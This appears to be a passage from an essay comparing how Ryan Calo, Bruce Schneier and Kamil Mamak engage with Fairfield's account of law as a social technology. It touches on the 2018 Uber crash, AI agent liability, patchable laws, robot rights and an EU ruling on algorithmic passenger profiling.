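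Calo limits the word "technology" to physical or digital objects and systems that people make to change what they are able to do, which he calls their "affordances". His definition excludes recipes and Taylorism, a method of organizing factory work by breaking it into timed steps. He says that there is no right or wrong definition and claims no "primacy" for his own. He is setting the scope of his own book, so he neither refutes Fairfield nor offers much of an endorsement.

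He explained the choice to the privacy scholar Danielle Citron in *Law and Technology*, on the Internet Archive and Authors Alliance podcast Future Knowledge. He said he wanted to "lean into the thinness, the materiality of technology", which he thinks creates some of the interesting legal puzzles.

Calo gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that struck and killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona in 2018. Uber had hired someone to sit in the car for long shifts and monitor it. She had looked away, and prosecutors charged her. But the car was a Volvo that came with automatic collision avoidance, which Uber had switched off while testing its own system. Calo thinks the law tends to focus on whoever was at the scene and to miss the people whose decisions are hidden in how the machine was set up.

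His definition suits this problem because it directs lawyers to an object that somebody designed. From there they can work back to the calls and emails in which Uber decided to turn off the Volvo's system.

Under Fairfield's definition, the woman in the driver's seat was also a safety technology, a social arrangement meant to do much the same job as automatic braking. Uber gave up the automatic braking and relied on her, although people, unlike machines, get bored. The comparison doesn't require Fairfield's definition, but the definition encourages people to look for such comparisons.

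Treating law as a technology is less helpful for deciding who should pay. Calo writes in his book that law "must decide who owes what to whom", a line quoted in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review work they admire. Even if the car, the monitor and the criminal code are all technologies, a court still has to find the people who owed the dead woman a duty. Calo separates law from the things it regulates, which makes that question easier to ask.

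Fairfield's main argument also depends on how he defines technology. He argues that law can't always lag behind technology because law is itself a technology. Someone who uses the word as Calo does can coherently say that legislatures change rules more slowly than companies change products, and may be right. Fairfield's own terms allow the same claim, that social technology lags behind hard technology. Whether it does is a question of fact that a definition can't settle, though his examples of countries that regulated quickly are relevant evidence.

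Calo takes a similar view of technology, though he doesn't call law a technology. He said that technology "poses as inevitable when in fact it's contingent", and he opens his book with the Amish, who ask whether a new tool fits their values of community and service before they accept it. They often choose an older version because it fits better. He also wants legal scholars who recommend a rule to state their goal, whether to restore what a technology disrupted or to bring about something new. Fairfield makes much the same demand when he complains that lawyers no longer supply a "guiding why".

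### Whether to start with a definition

Calo and Fairfield differ more on where to begin. Calo proposes four steps for analyzing a new technology: define it, work out its effects on people and institutions, judge them by a stated standard, and choose among the available legal remedies. For a Senate aide whose boss is worried about augmented reality, the first step means deciding whether the subject is Pokémon Go, the displays in fighter jets or the ghosts in a haunted-house ride. Fairfield is suspicious of demands for definitions because he watched companies use them to stall Do Not Track.

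Calo's own stories support both of them. When he testified to the Senate about police drones, a small quadcopter that had a couple of cameras and could fly for 15 minutes sat on the table throughout the hearing. He told Future Knowledge that he had recently seen a police drone that could fly for an hour and had radar and night vision. Lawmakers had written rules for the drone in front of them, but people were worried about aerial surveillance.

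Calo concludes that lawmakers should define a technology by what it lets people do that they couldn't do before. Fairfield could reply that companies use definitions to get what they want, and that Google's lobbyists had suggested to Nevada how to define a driverless car. But Nevada couldn't have regulated some cars and not others without a definition. Calo, then at Stanford, helped rewrite the law.

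AI fits Fairfield's definition more easily than Calo's. When Citron asked Calo whether he had a framework for all of AI, he said that AI isn't a thing like a train but "a set of techniques" for approximating some part of human thinking with machines. Fairfield's definition covers techniques, but Calo's covers them only once someone has built them into an object or system.

Calo deals with this by analyzing something narrower. His example is AI agents, which pursue a goal through several steps and may then act, for instance by buying a book or trading a stock. He thinks courts should be more willing to hold developers liable only for carelessness if there are accepted standards of care and the agents help people, such as by handling the forms and phone calls that use up their free time. If the agents mainly replace paid workers and make the rich richer, he sees a weaker case for sparing developers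 strict liability, under which they would pay for harm however careful they had been.

### Patching the law

In 2021, soon after the book came out, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier referred readers to it in *The Coming AI Hackers*. He expected AI to find loopholes in tax codes as it finds flaws in software. This could also help the public, because anyone could run the text of a tax bill through such a system and publish its loopholes before legislators voted. But this only helps if governments can close a loophole quickly, so Schneier wanted laws to be as "patchable" as phone software.

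He called this a hard problem that was beyond the scope of his essay and not very different from building governments that can work at the speed of the information age. He noted that the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield, Julie Cohen, Jamie Susskind and Fairfield were writing about building such governments. His endnote cited Fairfield's whole book in passing, without a page number, and he didn't say whether he found the argument convincing. But he treated the pacing problem as real and unsolved, and added that "much more work" was needed.

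Schneier and Fairfield both compare changing the law to updating software. Schneier's patch is an amendment to the text of a rule, while Fairfield's upgrade starts earlier, when people find new words for what is happening to them.

Schneier also mentions that a loophole can become so entrenched that closing it is politically impossible. New words may not remove this obstacle, because the people who profit from a tax loophole can block its repair even when everyone understands it and has a name for it. Fairfield's best reply would probably be that a good name helps a loophole's opponents organize, as he thinks it did with #MeToo. But people have long complained about tax loopholes under that name.

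### Robot rights

Kamil Mamak, the Kraków scholar with five works on the Crossref list, made more use of the idea of social technology. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021), he argued that a robot could have legal rights. "Law is a social technology," he wrote, citing Fairfield, and people can in theory do whatever they want with it. He illustrated this with the story that the emperor Caligula made his horse a consul, though he doubts that it happened. A better example is ships, which have had formal legal status in the past because people needed them to.

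Mamak borrows the flexibility of Fairfield's account but leaves out its condition that a cooperative fiction exists only while people act as if it does. An emperor therefore can't create one alone. Caligula's order would not have made his horse a consul if no official had treated it as one. Mamak's "in theory" may allow for this, and he needed only the point that nothing in the nature of law rules out rights for robots.

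The rest of his article addresses what he considers a separate question, whether people should ever save a robot instead of a human. He says no, at least under present law, and warns that someone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot could be committing a crime. He recommends that humanoid robots carry a visible mark, such as a light on the head, so that a driver in an emergency can tell them from humans. He also recommends that they signal to self-driving cars that they aren't human. Fairfield would call these measures hard technology that serves a legal rule.

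Mamak also discusses the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks the status of AI systems will depend partly on their place "in our social life, in language, and in human culture". This view is closer to Fairfield's account of language, though Mamak doesn't connect the two. If Coeckelbergh is right, the way people talk about robots could affect whether robots get rights, much as Fairfield says that new norms start in conversation.

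### The missing account of language

Calo, Schneier and Mamak all respond to topics from the first part of the book, namely law's speed and its status as a technology. None of them discusses the longest part, which is about language and legal fictions, and there is no evidence yet that any work on AI governance builds on it. The Crossref list does include an article on changes in writing systems by Florian Coulmas, a linguist, whose field is relevant to that part.

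The book hasn't become a standard reference on the pacing problem either. Dickinson's 2026 article has a section on the problem that relies on older work, including Gary Marchant's 2011 chapter on what he sees as a "growing gap" between law and new technologies.

Haitsma's subject, the European Court of Justice's ruling on the profiling of air passengers, would suit Fairfield's account of language well, because the court derived a limit on AI from an ordinary word. A 2016 European directive lets authorities check passengers' data against "pre-determined criteria" to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2022, the court held that "pre-determined" rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria without human review. One of its concerns was that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had picked someone out, which would make the decision hard to challenge.
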